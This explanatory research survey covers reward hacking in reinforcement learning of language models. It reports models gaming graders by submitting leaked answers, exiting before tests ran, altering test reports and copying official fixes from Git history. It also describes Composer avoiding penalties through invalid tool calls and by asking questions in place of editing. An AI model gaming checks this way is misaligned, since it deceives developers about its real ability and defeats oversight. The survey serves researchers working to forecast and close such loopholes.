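The collection contained 14,399 tasks, each with its own grader. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each task's instructions, files and grader without running anything. It found a fault in more than 60% of the tasks, most often a grader that would accept work that did not solve the task. A second model rechecked a sample and gave the same label to 94 of the 105 tasks marked faulty but only 6 of the 15 marked clean, so the true share of faulty tasks may be even higher.

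The "exit 0" case is a single attempt at a single task, so it does not show that the policy adopted the trick across tasks. Another attempt suggests a habit that could spread more widely, because looking for a leaked answer works on any task where somebody has left one. The agent had to reconstruct a text from a video and found a file with the expected answer. It first tried the task honestly and compared its result with the file. The similarity was 0.37, well below the required 0.85, so it submitted the text from the file.

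Other graders in the collection gave correct work no reward. The reference answer for one was a probability of 0.664815, but following the instructions led to 0.664799. A candidate set containing only tricks would not reveal such errors, which lower the reward for honest work and so make tricks relatively more rewarding.

Running a few simple candidates on every task would catch some of these faults. *LEGO-RL* (2026) found that in about 2.5% of the coding tasks it inspected, the grader wrongly applied the reference fix itself. An agent could then pass without changing anything, and running a candidate that does nothing would have revealed this.

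### Loopholes that companies found during training

Some loopholes lie outside the reward function. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. The system originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Training made ordinary failures less likely but had no such effect on the discarded ones, which would explain why invalid calls spread. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

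Many candidate sets would include a malformed output, but a team that scored it with the reward function alone would have missed the problem, because the advantage came from the step that removed the output before grading. A forecast has to cover every step between the output and the update.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Each question might look sensible on its own, but the team was monitoring how often the model edited code and noticed that the rate was falling. Comparing average rewards, as Bottman and Oblomkov did for honesty and bluffing, could have predicted this if someone had thought to compare asking with editing.

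OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that is much harder to imagine anyone including in a candidate set. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI found this only because users had complained about the model's manner and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their investigation. Months later, the company traced the habit to a reward for a selectable "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same problem without them.

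Nobody would have listed goblins as a likely trick. But the audit compared the rewards of outputs with and without a given word, and a team could run the same comparison for thousands of words at once on samples from the starting policy. The team would need enough samples for the word to appear, and would have to separate real effects from chance. A forecast limited to the Nerdy prompt would still have been too narrow, because mentions of the creatures rose at nearly the same relative rate without it. OpenAI also reused outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which may have passed the habit on to later models.

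Other misses are now easy to avoid because several teams have published them. In both *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) and *Maco-RL* (2026), agents found a bug's official fix in the project's Git history, which records past changes to the code. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* and *MiMo-V2.6*, agents also downloaded corrected code from the internet. Anyone preparing a similar coding environment should now list both strategies.

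Xiaomi had a "hack agent" search its environments for exploits before training. The agent found many that the company had not seen in earlier runs. Xiaomi closed them and repeated the search until the agent found no more. In the final run, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of outputs, or fewer than 500 in a step of 25,000. The training system also set the reward of some confirmed hacks to zero, so the search alone does not explain the low share. Because Xiaomi closed the exploits before training, nobody knows how many of them the policy would have learned.

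### Known exploits that models did not learn

Teams that deliberately left exploits open have sometimes had trouble getting models to use them. For example, the Qwen3 models that EleutherAI trained barely learned to hack unless prompted, even though some of the exploits were as simple as adding a particular comment to the program. EleutherAI varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and let models try again after feedback on a first attempt. In the example run it published, the measure of hacking still rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Ranking candidate outputs by reward would have put the exploits at the top, since each could earn a pass without a correct program. The ranking could not have reflected the poor transfer between problems, which EleutherAI suspects is why the models learned so little hacking.

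*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a smaller experiment whose author recorded predictions in advance. It used a word-guessing game in which a green tile marks a right letter in the right place and a yellow tile marks a right letter in the wrong place. The author fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to play competently, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for tiles. A model could "farm" this reward by making guesses that earned tiles without solving the game. The author ran seven versions, predicted hacking in the last four, and was wrong all four times.

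The early versions used the average tile score per turn, and farming was worth only 0.03 to 0.04 more than normal play. The models mostly earned more tiles by getting better at the game. In one run the share of games solved rose from 57.5% to 68%.

For the last two runs, the author added up the scores over all turns and gave extra weight to yellow tiles. A model that prolonged its games to collect more reward could realistically earn 3.2 to 3.4, compared with about 2.0 for one that solved them quickly. The starting policy's own six-turn games already earned about 2.00 on average, compared with 1.06 for its two-turn games. Both comparisons suggested that the model would learn to prolong its games.

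For a while it did. Between groups 60 and 80 of the first of these runs, the average game grew to six turns and the reward reached 2.75, but by group 100, when the run ended, they had fallen to 3.75 turns and 1.73. The author repeated the run without a KL penalty, and the final policy again did not meet the test for hacking. The author attributes this to a combination of the competent starting policy, the KL penalty where there was one, training on the model's own games and, in the early runs, the averaged reward. The model was certainly able to farm. After the author fine-tuned it on games played by a scripted farmer, its average tile score rose from about 0.4 to 0.52, and it solved only 12.5% of its games.

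These failures are weaker evidence than they look. Each version had a single seed, and the outcome of the run that farmed for a while depended on when that run ended. The test for hacking also required a rise in the average tile score, although the last two runs rewarded the sum. Without the KL penalty, the model solved as many games as before but took slightly longer, which the summed reward would favour. That difference may be noise, because a larger one in another part of the project disappeared when the author repeated the experiment.

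A third group of studies had to tell models about the hacks. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to hack their training environments also became misaligned in other ways. In 2026 Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They left three hacks open, including exiting before the tests ran and altering the test report. The programming problems were so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 5%, so hacks should have scored far above honest attempts. But models that had no information about the hacks never used them before training.

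Like Anthropic, the researchers therefore gave the model information about the hacks. In one setting, they described the hacks in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In another, they fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 synthetic blog posts, news articles and other documents that described the hacks.

| Source of information about the hacks | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
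|---|---|---|
| Prompt | learned to hack at most penalty settings | learned to hack at most penalty settings |
| Documents | learned to hack | did not learn |
| Both | learned to hack | learned to hack |

Models that had read the documents hacked very rarely when the prompt gave no hint. They learned to hack only after the researchers increased the number of outputs per prompt and relaxed the cap on updates. This suggests that the main obstacle was a shortage of sampled hacks. For comparison, the model in *Steering RL Training* learned its hack from a starting frequency of 0.09%.

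The GPT-OSS results also make it hard to call a model family prone or resistant to hacking. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS carried exploits over to new problems much more readily than Qwen did, but here it failed to learn from documents that were enough for Olmo.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses the same two ways of informing models. Such experiments can show how a hack spreads once a model knows about it, but they reveal little about how often a model would discover it on its own.

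Golechha and colleagues also saw a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learn to hack, collapse to almost no reward, and then learn to hack again more robustly. They could not explain this. A hack that has disappeared by the last step of a Wordle run may also come back in a longer run.

### Why these cases do not give an error rate

Counting these misses and false alarms does not show how often forecasts fail, because teams have little reason to write about a run in which nothing odd happened. Suppose 100 teams each make a forecast and 10 are wrong. If 8 of those 10 teams publish but only 3 of the other 90 do, 8 of the 11 published forecasts are wrong, though the true error rate is 10%.

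Teams probably also publish the two kinds of error at different rates. A surprising hack makes a good story, while a team that fails to produce an expected one may drop the project. Successful warnings are especially hard to count because developers close the loophole before training can test the forecast, as happened at Xiaomi. To measure an error rate, teams would have to record forecasts for a whole series of runs in advance, leave at least some loopholes open, and publish every result.

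### Whether training goes beyond what the starting policy can sample

The models that hacked only after somebody told them how are relevant to a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything it could not already produce. If it can't, a large enough sample of the starting policy's outputs would contain every strategy that training could teach, and a strategy would be missed only because the sample was too small.

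The best-known evidence for this view comes from a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which compared the pass@k of models before and after reinforcement learning. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the study found that training often raised the success rate on a single attempt but did not expand, and sometimes narrowed, the set of problems the model could solve in many attempts. On this reading, training mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

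*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 grade-school problems. The starting model got them wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, and got them right after training. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem from the starting model, it solved every one at least once. But its success rate on a single sampled answer was already 23.5%, so these problems were not especially hard for the starting model.

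Large values of k can also overstate the starting model's ability, because lucky guesses count. The answers in the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time.

One reply is that the training runs were too short. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 study arguing that prolonged training can teach a model to solve some problems that the starting model missed even with extensive sampling.

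Yao and colleagues offer another reply, that training an agent combines skills the model already has. In their data, habits such as checking the result before finishing predicted success fairly well (AUC 0.74), while the presence of individual skills barely predicted it (about 0.55). This correlation does not prove that the habits caused the success.

Training could teach a policy a combination of steps too rare to appear in any practical sample of its starting outputs. Suppose a trick needs two independent steps, and the starting policy takes each of them once in 1,000 outputs. Both occur together once in a million, so a sample of 10,000 outputs would almost certainly not contain the trick. If the first step alone earns some reward, training may raise it to half of all outputs, and the full trick then appears once in 2,000. Without that reward, training would not make the trick more common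 in this way.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in an agent that searches for information. They gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 questions of three kinds. Some questions needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first.

| Questions | Solved before training | Solved after | Newly solved | No longer solved |
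|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, without search or training | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do. They stress that on the dependent searches, the trained agent's lead over the starting model grew as both got more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found.

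The numbers are small, however. Three maths problems became solvable and three stopped being solvable, although the agent had not trained on maths. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. A question that the starting model answers correctly 1% of the time has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. The researchers' explanation is that training favoured existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer, which supporters of the narrower view could also accept.

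The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *What RL Brings to Reasoning* described the question as debated. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that if the starting model cannot generate any correct answers, no algorithm in a broad family can make progress. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes this strict limit from what a run happens to sample, and argues that the limit's severity depends on the starting policy, the task and the length of training. The strict limit excludes very little for language models, so a forecaster needs to know how rare a strategy can be at the start and still take over.

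The pass@k studies measure correct answers, so they do not settle this question for hacks. The judge-fooling replies fit the narrower view, since the starting policy could presumably write "Thought process:" and stop. Sampling could also have found the exploit in *Steering RL Training*, since 1,000 samples had about a 59% chance of containing at least one attempt. The increasingly complicated template code in *Gaia2* looks more like something training built up in stages, but nobody has reported how many samples from the starting policy would have been needed to find it.
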